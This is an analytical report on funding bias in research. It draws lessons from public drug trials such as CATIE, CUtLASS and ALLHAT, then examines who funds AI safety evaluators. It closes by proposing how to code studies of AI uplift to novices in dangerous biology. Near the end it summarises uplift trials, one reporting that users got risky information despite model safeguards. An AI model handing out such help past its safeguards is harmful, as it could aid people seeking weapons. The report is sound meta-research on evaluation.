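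Patient selection limits the perphenazine result more seriously. The investigators did not assign the drug to the 231 patients with tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements that long-term antipsychotic use can cause. They left these patients out of every comparison with perphenazine, so the comparisons are fair but don't apply to the people with the most reason to fear an older drug. Eighteen months may also be too short for new cases of tardive dyskinesia to appear. The trial excluded patients in their first episode of schizophrenia, and participants had first received an antipsychotic about 14 years earlier on average.

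CATIE had a 76% chance of detecting a 12-percentage-point difference in stopping rates between perphenazine and a newer drug, but only a 58% chance for comparisons with ziprasidone, which was added after about 40% of patients had enrolled. The trial therefore can't show that perphenazine and the newer drugs are equally good, but it is better at ruling out large advantages for the newer drugs. At the end of the confidence interval most favorable to quetiapine, patients would stop taking it at a rate only 7% lower than perphenazine, a small advantage for a drug that was supposed to be a major advance.

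Dropout, a serious problem in most trials, matters less in CATIE because stopping treatment was the main outcome. It still affects CATIE's symptom scores, because when three quarters of patients leave, researchers have to guess how they would have scored. The main outcome's weakness is that patients stop for many reasons. Of the 1,061 who stopped, 428 did so by their own decision, which could reflect side effects, lack of benefit or not wanting to take pills.

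### CUtLASS: quality of life in the British health service

CATIE's result could have been specific to perphenazine. The Cost Utility of the Latest Antipsychotic Drugs in Schizophrenia Study (CUtLASS 1) instead compared older and newer antipsychotics as classes. The research program of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) funded it, with no industry money. *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Effect on Quality of Life* (Jones, Barnes and colleagues, 2006) reports on 227 patients whose psychiatrists had already decided to change their medication because it was not working or had bad side effects. Each psychiatrist named the older drug and the newer drug they would choose for the patient, who was then randomly assigned to one of the two classes. The trial excluded clozapine, which doctors reserve for patients whom other drugs have failed.

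The main outcome was a quality-of-life score based on an interview about friendships, work, motivation and daily activities. Patients and doctors knew which drug the patient was taking, but the interviewers did not. *Antipsychotics equivalent?* (2007) lists better quality of life among the reasons US psychiatrists generally preferred the newer drugs, so CUtLASS tested one of the beliefs behind their prescribing.

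Jones's team predicted that patients on newer drugs would score 5 points higher over the year than patients on older drugs, on a scale where the average patient started at about 43. Patients assigned to older drugs instead scored 1.7 points higher, with a confidence interval from 4.5 points in favor of the older drugs to 1.1 in favor of the newer ones. That range excludes the predicted 5-point advantage, but it doesn't show that the older drugs are better.

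Jones and colleagues aimed for 254 patients but fell short, and they estimate that the trial had 75% power. Low power is a good reason to distrust a finding of "no difference", but a much weaker one when the confidence interval excludes the effect people had claimed.

A better objection is that many patients changed class during the year. After 12 weeks, 17% of those assigned to an older drug had switched to a newer one, and 18% of those assigned to a newer drug had switched to an older one. After a year the figures were 43% and 32%. The analysis properly kept everyone in their original group, but switching made the groups more alike in the drugs they took. Suppose newer drugs add 5 points, and only while a patient is taking them. The trial should then have shown an average advantage of about 2 points over its three assessments. That is still outside the interval, so the predicted benefit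 looks wrong even after allowing for switching, but a true advantage of 2 points could easily have gone undetected.

Psychiatrists chose sulpiride for 58 of the 118 patients in the older-drug group and haloperidol, the usual comparator in industry trials, for only eight. Some doctors think sulpiride causes fewer movement problems than other older drugs. Jones's team reply that sulpiride would have to be remarkably good to cancel out a real advantage for the whole newer class, and that a systematic review had not found that it was. Still, the trial tested the older drugs that British psychiatrists chose, so its result may not hold for haloperidol.

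Patient selection probably worked against the older drugs, because most patients were doing badly on an older drug when they entered the trial, and half of them were then given another older drug. The psychiatrists' expectations probably didn't help the older drugs either. Jones's team say that if they had any bias, it favored the newer drugs, and that the result surprised them.

CUtLASS grouped risperidone, olanzapine, quetiapine and two other newer drugs together, so it did not overturn the ranking of any one of them. If one drug improved quality of life and another reduced it, the average would not show either effect. A companion trial with the same design found that clozapine was better than other newer drugs for patients whom earlier treatment had failed, so the design could detect a difference.

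### ALLHAT: an old diuretic against newer blood-pressure drugs

Both antipsychotic trials measured how patients did on treatment over about a year. ALLHAT, the Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial, was large and long enough to count heart attacks and deaths. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored it, and Pfizer, which sold two of the drugs tested, contributed money and medicines.

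Diuretics are cheap drugs that lower blood pressure by making the body pass more salt and water. They fell from 56% of US prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs in 1982 to 27% in 1992, according to *Major Outcomes in High-Risk Hypertensive Patients* (Furberg, Wright and colleagues, 2002). Large trials had shown that some newer drugs prevented heart attacks and strokes better than a placebo, but it was unclear whether they worked better than a diuretic.

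Between 1994 and 1998 the investigators randomized 42,418 people aged 55 or over who had high blood pressure and at least one other risk factor for heart disease. They assigned 15,255 to the diuretic chlorthalidone and about 9,000 each to amlodipine (a calcium channel blocker), lisinopril (an ACE inhibitor) and doxazosin (an alpha-blocker). They ended the doxazosin part of the trial early, in 2000, and reported that chlorthalidone was better than doxazosin at preventing cardiovascular events, particularly heart failure. They followed the other groups for an average of 4.9 years.

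| Outcome within six years | Chlorthalidone | Amlodipine | Lisinopril |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or death from coronary heart disease (primary) | 11.5% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| Death from any cause | 17.3% | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Stroke | 5.6% | 5.4% | **6.3%** |
| Heart failure | 7.7% | **10.2%** | **8.7%** |
| Any major cardiovascular disease | 30.9% | 32.0% | **33.3%** |

Figures in bold differ significantly from those for chlorthalidone. The drugs tied on the primary outcome, and the diuretic's advantage came from secondary outcomes. Furberg and colleagues nevertheless concluded that diuretics were "superior in preventing 1 or more major forms of CVD" and should be the first choice. If a drug company had written that in the same position, critics might well have called it spin. The conclusion is easier to defend here because the investigators had chosen these secondary outcomes in advance,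 and because the diuretic was cheaper, so a tie was enough to justify trying it first.

The stroke result is the weakest part of the case for the diuretic. Systolic blood pressure was about 2 mm Hg higher in patients on lisinopril than in those on chlorthalidone, and 4 mm Hg higher among Black patients, partly because of the trial's rules on adding a second drug. When the first drug was not enough, doctors mostly had to add drugs such as atenolol or clonidine. In ordinary practice, they could have combined lisinopril with a diuretic or a calcium channel blocker. Furberg estimated that a gap of 2 to 3 mm Hg might explain a 6% to 12% difference in strokes, which is less than the 15% difference found overall.

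Patient selection matters here too, because 35% of the participants were Black and ACE inhibitors such as lisinopril tend to lower blood pressure less in Black patients. The stroke rate was 40% higher on lisinopril than on the diuretic chlorthalidone among Black participants, but no higher among the others. So ALLHAT isn't evidence that lisinopril is worse than a diuretic at preventing strokes in patients who aren't Black.

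The heart-failure result is stronger for amlodipine than for lisinopril. Participants taking amlodipine had a 38% higher risk of heart failure than those taking chlorthalidone, and a 35% higher risk of heart failure that led to hospital admission or death. For lisinopril, the increase in these severe cases was 10% and not significant. These comparisons may be complicated by earlier treatment, because 90% of participants were already taking a blood-pressure drug and stopped it when they began the trial. Some of those who switched to amlodipine or lisinopril may have stopped a diuretic that had been controlling early heart failure.

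The diuretic also had a drawback. Among participants without diabetes at the start, 11.6% of the chlorthalidone group had blood sugar in the diabetic range after four years, compared with 9.8% on amlodipine and 8.1% on lisinopril. Diabetes can take many years to damage the heart, so a five-year trial might have ended too soon to detect the harm. Yamal, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Mortality and Morbidity Among Individuals With Hypertension*, followed the participants' records for up to 23 years and found no significant difference in cardiovascular deaths between the groups. That is reassuring, but patients could change drugs once the trial ended, which would tend to make the groups more alike.

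ALLHAT overturned the assumption that newer blood-pressure drugs protect the heart better than a diuretic, but it didn't contradict a body of trial results. Two earlier comparisons of calcium channel blockers with older drugs had also found no significant difference in heart attacks or strokes. Public trials can also dispel unfair suspicions about a company's drug. Some researchers had suspected calcium channel blockers of causing cancer and extra deaths, and ALLHAT found no sign of either with amlodipine.

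ALLHAT's results formed a major part of JNC-7, the next US national guideline on blood pressure, according to *Effects of Posttrial Antihypertensive Drugs on Morbidity and Mortality*. A guideline is only advice, so we can't tell from its adoption how many doctors went back to prescribing diuretics.

### When public and company trials disagree

A public trial can contradict company trials without the company trials being biased, because the two may have used different comparison drugs or doses. Companies usually tested newer antipsychotics against haloperidol, often at fairly high doses. Lieberman's team chose perphenazine, a less potent drug, and kept its dose moderate to avoid the movement side effects that may have biased earlier comparisons. Leucht and colleagues found that all the newer drugs caused fewer of these side effects than haloperidol, but that the difference was less clear against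 less potent older drugs. The company trials could be accurate about haloperidol and still mislead a doctor choosing between olanzapine and perphenazine.

Unlike sorting published trials by funder, a new trial can reveal a flaw in the standard comparator, but only if its designers depart from the standard method. A publicly funded trial that also used high-dose haloperidol as the comparator would probably have repeated the companies' result.

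Leucht's team see less conflict between the public trials and the rest of the evidence than the headlines suggested. They pooled 150 double-blind trials of newer against older drugs, with 21,533 participants, along with 65 others. Only four of the nine newer drugs, including olanzapine and risperidone, reduced symptoms more than the older ones. Risperidone's advantage was just 0.13 standard deviations, which CATIE could easily have missed. On this reading, the published trials already contained evidence against treating the newer drugs as a superior class, and the public trials made that evidence much harder to ignore.

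A public funder may also have a preference. The NHS pays for its patients' drugs and would save money if the cheaper class worked as well, an interest that Jones and colleagues acknowledge. Antipsychotics made up only 2% to 4% of the cost of each patient's care in their trial, but the savings would add up across a whole health service. The researchers' private ties mostly gave them the opposite incentive. Jones had consulted for Lilly and Janssen, and 20 ALLHAT authors declared industry ties, 14 of them to Pfizer. Those ties are unlikely to explain results that favored old, cheap drugs.

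### Cost and delay

Independent trials on this scale are slow and expensive. CATIE ran from January 2001 to December 2004, and its results appeared the following September. ALLHAT enrolled its first patient in February 1994, and its main results appeared in December 2002. CUtLASS began recruiting in July 1999, and its results appeared in October 2006. CATIE reportedly cost a little over $40 million and ALLHAT more than $100 million.

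The savings can be far larger than that. Furberg and colleagues cite an estimate that US health care would have spent $3.1 billion less on blood-pressure drugs if doctors had kept to their 1982 prescribing pattern. A trial that settled the question in the early 1980s might have saved many times its cost, provided doctors acted on the results.

The delay is harder to fix with money. Regulators approved the antipsychotic aripiprazole in November 2002, too late for CATIE to include it in this comparison, and angiotensin-receptor blockers, a new class of blood-pressure drugs, arrived after the ALLHAT investigators had designed their trial. Independent tests of AI models would have to be much faster, because developers replace models far more often than drug companies replace drugs.

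Waiting also makes a trial harder to run. Doctors are willing to assign treatments at random only while they are unsure which is better. While CUtLASS was recruiting, psychiatrists became more convinced that the newer drugs were better, and Jones's team found it harder to enroll patients.

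## Who pays for AI safety research and what has been measured

The main funders of AI safety research are AI developers, philanthropic donors and governments. Their interests are harder to identify than those of a drug company testing its own product, because each could plausibly gain from either alarming or reassuring findings.

### AI developers

Companies that build and sell AI models pay for a good deal of safety research by employing the people who do it. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that these companies have financial reasons not to study or publicize findings that might put off customers or bring regulation. Lawsuits add another reason, because a company's own research on the harms alleged could help the people suing it. Character.ai, for example, faces claims that its chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

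Developers' behavior in policy debates also suggests that they would like reassuring findings. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes an analysis of 100 news stories about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The researchers found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate influence, and one of the dominant arguments was that regulation stifles innovation. A company making this argument would presumably welcome research showing that there is little to regulate. But these events attract lobbyists, so the count can't show how typical the behavior is, and it doesn't cover research findings.

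Developers could also profit from alarm about AI. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay about philosophers who take money from the AI industry, points out that companies fund research on existential risks from AI, such as human extinction. It suggests that they may do so because this makes the technology look powerful. An investor who believes a company's next model could be dangerous may also believe it could be very valuable.

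Publishing alarming research would be a risky way to advertise, since the same research could persuade a government to restrict the product or a customer to avoid it. Whether a developer would welcome an alarming finding probably depends on what it shows. Evidence that a model can find security flaws as well as an expert makes the product look dangerous but also skilled, while evidence that it lies to its users only makes it look bad. Coders would therefore have to record a developer's interest separately for each question.

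Developers may also want accurate answers, because a company that misjudges its own model may sell something that harms its customers. That is a good reason to do the research honestly, but a weaker reason to publish it. Philip Morris, for example, did not publish its own laboratory's unwelcome findings on cigarette smoke.

### Philanthropic donors

Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder and adviser that works closely with the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple have given away more than $5 billion across all causes, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving announced its change of name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so older grants appear under the old name.

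On its AI fund's page, copied on Longterm Wiki, the funder states that AI could benefit people enormously but also poses "serious risks from misuse, accidents, loss of control, and other problems". The fund had made more than 480 grants. In *Request for Proposals*, a listing for its AI governance program, the funder invites projects that help reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Grants are typically $200,000 to $2 million a year.

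A study concluding that the risks from AI are small would weaken the case for a fund meant to reduce them, so the fund's staff might prefer alarming findings. Something like industrial selection could also occur, because researchers who think the danger is exaggerated are unlikely to apply for money to reduce it.

On the other hand, donors don't earn anything when people worry about AI. If AI turned out to be safe, Tuna and Moskovitz could spend the money on something else, and they would do more good by finding that out early. This argument is persuasive about donors, but less so about the program staff and grantees, whose jobs and reputations depend on the problem being important.

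Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, are some evidence that the funder doesn't pay only for alarming results. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving since 2022, worth $47.8 million in total. Epoch AI says its staff are split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and it acknowledges that some of its projects may speed AI up. A funder that wanted only frightening results would be unlikely to choose such a group. However, Epoch AI mostly measures how fast AI is improving, and evidence of rapid improvement can support Coefficient Giving's view that AI deserves attention.

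### Governments

Governments pay for some of this work too. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters. METR also has a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. Epoch AI has consulted for the same office and for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

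A single code for "government-funded" would combine funders with different interests, which can exist within the same government. An agency whose job is to supervise dangerous AI models has more work, and a better case for a larger budget, if models are dangerous. A ministry that wants AI companies to invest in its country may prefer to hear that the models are safe.

The argument against either reading is that governments need the right answer more than most funders do. Voters could blame officials for ignoring a danger that led to disaster, or for driving away an industry over a danger that did not exist. But officials may care more about avoiding whichever mistake voters would notice first.

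### Evaluators with several payers

Some safety research comes from outside evaluators, organizations that test AI models for dangerous abilities or behavior. Their funding statements show that developers, philanthropists and governments often support the same work.

METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant number of free tokens, the units in which developers charge for their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it tokens and access. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on that developer for access to unreleased models, and the developer could withdraw this access after an unwelcome report.

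METR also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. It used to be open to them if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding, as Barnes explained on METR's behalf in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

Apollo Research takes the opposite approach to payment. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and says that Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay market rates. Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome, and it recuses staff who have a financial interest in the organization under evaluation. These rules prevent the most obvious abuses, but they can't remove an evaluator's interest in getting the next contract, which is the usual worry when a company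 pays for its own inspection.

Apollo also has philanthropic funding. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a grant of $2,178,700. One of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers in technical AI safety previously worked at Apollo as a research scientist, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and setting up a team to build safety products. The first product would monitor AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Apollo could therefore have reason both to reassure the developers that hire it and to worry potential buyers of its monitoring product.

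Coefficient Giving provides about 96% of the donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. Epoch AI has also done paid or joint work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI. It invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, which it says will pay off in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is sensible hedging, but it gives an organization that forecasts AI progress a financial stake in that progress. Epoch AI says that when it chooses partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

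FAR.AI, another safety research organization, promises in *We are committed to transparency* to disclose what share of its revenue comes from consulting for developers. It also retains the right to publish insights that don't reveal confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. If every evaluator published its share of revenue from consulting for developers, researchers classifying studies could measure how much a study's authors depended on developers, instead of just labeling those authors "independent" or "industry-funded".

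### The comparison with tobacco

Many critics of AI companies compare them with cigarette companies. The comparison goes back to *The Grey Hoodie Project*, in which Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) examined how large technology companies fund university research. They argue that tobacco companies funded universities to improve their image, influence the universities' decisions, steer researchers' questions and find sympathetic academics, and that technology companies' money can do the same. They cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

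Abdalla and Abdalla also checked which computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had ever received a grant or award from a large technology company.

| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share funded, if known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

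The counts show that company money is common among people who write about the ethics of AI. The share is the same for AI researchers in general, so the counts are not evidence that companies target people who write about ethics. The percentages also leave out everyone whose funding was unclear. If none of those people had company money, the figure for professors who had published on ethics would fall from 58% to 39%. A professor who won one small award ten years earlier also counts the same as one who depends on Google's money every year.

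Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge several weaknesses in the analogy between technology and tobacco companies. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, which few would say of cigarette companies. It is easier to link smoking to a death than to show that an algorithm has damaged democracy. Researchers often can't study technology companies' systems without the companies' cooperation, so even critics may have ties to them. Abdalla and Abdalla also say they can't prove that technology companies intended to influence academia, because they don't have internal documents like those from the tobacco companies.

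They also write that they chose tobacco partly to "leverage the negative gut reaction" to tobacco companies' funding of universities. This is a poor use of the analogy, because readers' dislike of those companies is not evidence about AI research. The comparison is more useful for suggesting where funders might have influence, such as in the choice of research questions or the sponsorship of conferences.

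The analogy is also weak because the funders of AI safety research don't all have the same interests. Unlike the cigarette companies, AI developers may want different answers to different questions, and some large donors consider AI a serious danger. Developers also publish much of their safety research, including work on how their own models can go wrong, though outsiders can't tell how much they hold back.

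Another objection is that researchers have incentives to criticize AI even without funding. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* discusses an open letter, with more than 150 signatories, asking philosophy journals to require authors to disclose ties to AI companies. The essay supports disclosure but argues that philosophers build careers by finding problems with AI, so a few industry-funded enthusiasts make the literature less lopsided. It adds that foundations also steer research, citing the Mellon Foundation's preference for work on social justice. These are reasons to record every funder's interest, but they don't show that the critics are biased. The main reason philosophers criticize AI may be that most of their criticisms are right.

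### Undisclosed ties

Critics and defenders of industry funding largely agree that authors should disclose it, but many authors don't. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example from the debate over AI regulation, a 2024 article in which seventeen researchers argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence of risk before committing to strong measures. The article did not mention that five of them had positions at for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. A later note stated that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not identify those affiliations.

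Casper and colleagues call this a red flag, and compare such appeals for evidence with those that defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels once made. The omission matters because a legislator who saw only university affiliations might have read the article differently. But the affiliations don't show that the argument was wrong or insincere, since people who honestly think the evidence is thin would also ask for more. Casper's team also take a side, arguing that governments should already be passing rules that bring evidence of AI risks to light.

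The best count of such omissions comes from social media research, a neighboring field where scientists also depend on companies for data. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for any funding from, employment by or collaboration with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted a tie if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which ranged from three to five years.

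They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% showed a tie anywhere in the text, including the authors' listed affiliations. Of the 227 articles that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. So in this field, a declaration of no competing interests is weak evidence that a study is independent.

The count includes ties that many authors would not think of as conflicts. The most common was past collaboration with company employees, and the company did not have to own the platform under study. Someone who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher might in good faith not disclose that in a study of Twitter. But the search also missed many ties. Bak-Coleman's team checked the CVs of journal editors and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a given company had funded an editor.

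About a third of the papers with an academic editor had an editor with a recent tie to industry, and 30% of the 82 reviewers who had made their names public had such a tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that 80% of the articles had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer, assuming that anonymous reviewers were similar to the named ones. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and reviewers who agree to be named may be unusual.

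AI safety research might have similar gaps in disclosure, because AI developers control access to their models much as Meta controls access to Facebook. Bak-Coleman's team did not examine AI safety research, so the 49% figure can't be applied to it. Much of this research comes from developers' own staff, whose affiliation is usually printed under the paper's title.

### What company researchers study

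Researchers have more often measured what scientists with company ties study than what they conclude. Bak-Coleman's team sorted the social media articles into five groups by the sources they cited. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. This fits the suspicion that companies prefer research that blames users. It could also mean that scientists who study users are more likely to seek out companies, and the team says it can't tell these explanations apart.

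Strauss and colleagues made a similar comparison for AI. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. An AI model classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research based on their titles and abstracts. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

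Safety and reliability papers made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on aligning models with their makers' intentions and testing them before release, and left most research on ethics and bias to universities. Strauss's team also searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to risks and uses that the team considers important once a product is on sale. The rates below are the team's counts divided by each group's total, 1,527 papers for the companies and 3,578 for the universities.

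| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Persuasion and flattery | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
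| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

These subjects appear in only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect them, but most of that neglect is common to both groups. Companies wrote about hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact, at twice the universities' rate, and about misinformation at about a third of the universities' rate. Both subjects could embarrass a developer, but hallucinations also annoy paying customers. The pattern therefore fits better with companies studying what improves their products than with companies studying only what flatters them, though it is only a hint because each row has so few papers.

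Some rows also have little to do with safety. Strauss's team classified only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers as safety research, so a company that published little on finance may not have been ignoring a danger. The team works for the AI Disclosures Project, whose name suggests that it favors disclosure, and the paper recommends that developers disclose more data. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the research.

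Strauss's team sorted papers by where the authors worked rather than by who funded the research, which is the main limitation for studying funding bias. A Stanford project with a Google grant would count as university research. The eleven institutions did not include METR, Apollo and other nonprofits, so the comparison leaves out many of the groups that safety philanthropies fund.

### Citations to funded papers

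Company research can also influence the field through the attention it attracts. In Strauss's data, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, grouped 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 by the funders named in their acknowledgments. The median paper with industry funding had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none.

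Their headline comparison is less reliable. They report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% of papers with other funding, but each percentage is the group's h-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. A group's h-index usually grows more slowly than its number of papers, so the calculation favors the industry-funded group, which was about a fifth the size of the other.

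The title also claims that industry-funded research is more insular, meaning that it favors citing other industry-funded research. Industry-funded papers did cite each other slightly more than other papers cited them, but papers with other funding and papers with no funding each favored their own group even more strongly. The data therefore don't support the claim that industry-funded research is more insular.

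Citations measure attention, which a paper can attract because it is good, comes with free software or has famous authors. Acknowledgments are also a poor guide to how developers pay for research. Google employees may write a paper without thanking any funder, and Gnewuch and Ruas would then apparently count it as unfunded.

### The missing measure of conclusions

None of these studies tests whether a safety paper's funder predicts the direction of its conclusion. If one OpenAI team reported that its model was dangerously persuasive and another reported that it was harmless, each paper would add one to Strauss's count for persuasion. Gnewuch and Ruas counted citations to AI papers of every kind, and Abdalla and Abdalla counted professors. Bak-Coleman's team looked for bias in the topics studied and left bias in findings to future work.

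Existing databases of funders would need substantial recoding before anyone could use them for such a test. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) extracted funding information from more than 100,000 scientific papers that cite AI models, to study how funding relates to scientists' use of those models. They found no funding section or acknowledgment in 44% of the papers. They also put all non-government money into one "private" category, which combines Google and OpenAI with Open Philanthropy. That is reasonable for their purpose, but in a study of safety conclusions it could hide a difference between funders, much as combining Lilly's trials with Janssen's would.

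## Comparing AI safety papers by funder

The drug and tobacco studies show how to test whether a safety paper's funder predicts its conclusion. A reader would collect papers that answer one question, record who paid for each, ask raters who don't know the funders to judge the conclusions, and compare the groups. This doesn't require any company's cooperation or much money. The hard parts are choosing the question and finding enough papers.

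### Choosing one question

Pooling every AI safety paper would tell us very little, even with a sample of thousands. Cochrane could pool drug and device studies because nearly all of them test whether a product works. AI safety papers have no common outcome, since one might measure how often a model lies to its users and another whether it can find security flaws. There is also no fixed meaning for a "favorable" result. If a model answers virology questions better than experts do, a drug company may want to buy it and a biosecurity official may want to restrict it.

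Funders also choose different questions, which can produce a gap without any bias, as different comparators can in drug trials. If developers mostly funded papers on questions with reassuring answers, and donors mostly funded ones on questions with alarming answers, their papers' conclusions would differ even if funding hadn't changed the answer to any question.

One workable question is whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, help novices with dangerous biology more than the internet alone does. Researchers call this extra help uplift. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the evidence on AI and biological weapons "limited and contested", and studies since then have reached conclusions on both sides. Another question that might be narrow enough is whether people can rely on a model's written reasoning to monitor it. The biology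 question has the advantage that many of its studies have a stated comparison point, because they compare people who have a model with people who don't.

A conclusion is then alarming if it places novices with a model meaningfully above that comparison point, and reassuring if it doesn't. Raters also need a category for mixed or unclear conclusions. They don't need a scale as fine as the six-point one Heres's team used, because that team's raters agreed much better on a conclusion's direction than on its strength.

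Even on this question, some studies use written tests and others use laboratory work, so the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing their uplift estimates directly. Coding only the direction of each result avoids averaging estimates that aren't comparable. But a written test may be more likely than a laboratory trial to find uplift, so coders also have to record the task.

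### Four papers on novices and biology

Four recent papers with different payers show what the coding involves.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants attempted harmless tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

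Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, again with or without models. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.4.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights tested an unreleased model, evidently Amazon's own. They had 527 novices write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either the model or an ordinary search engine. They counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range, both for new plans and for revisions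 of old ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would occur about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, a laboratory test confirmed that three people with ChatGPT and two without had produced the protein.

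| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about biology | Models did not substantially help novices complete laboratory tasks | Models substantially help novices with computer-based tasks | The model gave no material uplift in planning an attack | Results are consistent with uplift, but the trial was too small |
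| Comparison point | Internet without AI | Internet without AI | Search engine without AI | Internet without AI |
| Direction | Reassuring, with reservations | Alarming | Reassuring | Unclear, leaning alarming |
| Funder | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation | Not stated; most authors work at Scale AI or SecureBio | Presumably Amazon | Los Alamos |
| In-kind support | Staff of six AI developers helped with design and operations | Not stated | Access to an unreleased model | OpenAI provided ChatGPT and technical help |
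| Prior employment | Not stated | Three authors formerly at Scale AI | Two authors formerly at Amazon | Not stated |

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of AI developers, and Sentinel Bio is a philanthropic funder concerned with biological threats. Scale AI sells data and testing services to AI developers, and SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit.

### Where the coding gets difficult

A rater could reasonably code Hong's paper in a different direction. The abstract reports no substantial increase in completed procedures but also a "modest performance benefit". A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that participants with a model were 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The discussion also claims that models improved performance in growing cells, though that difference was significant only among participants who attended nearly every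 session. Raters should therefore code the conclusion in the abstract and record the main result separately.

Zhang's abstract also slightly overstates the data. It says that 89.6% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" getting risky information despite the models' safeguards. In the paper's analysis, these participants gave no indication of difficulty, which is a weaker claim because someone can have trouble without mentioning it.

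The funding is no easier to code. Hong's trial had money from developers, who would presumably prefer a finding that their models are harmless, and from a donor whose work assumes that biological threats are serious. Both funders had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, though Hong's team report that funders had no authority over the design. A coder should put this trial in a mixed group. A coder who read only the declaration of interests would have classed it as independent, because the authors declared no competing interests.

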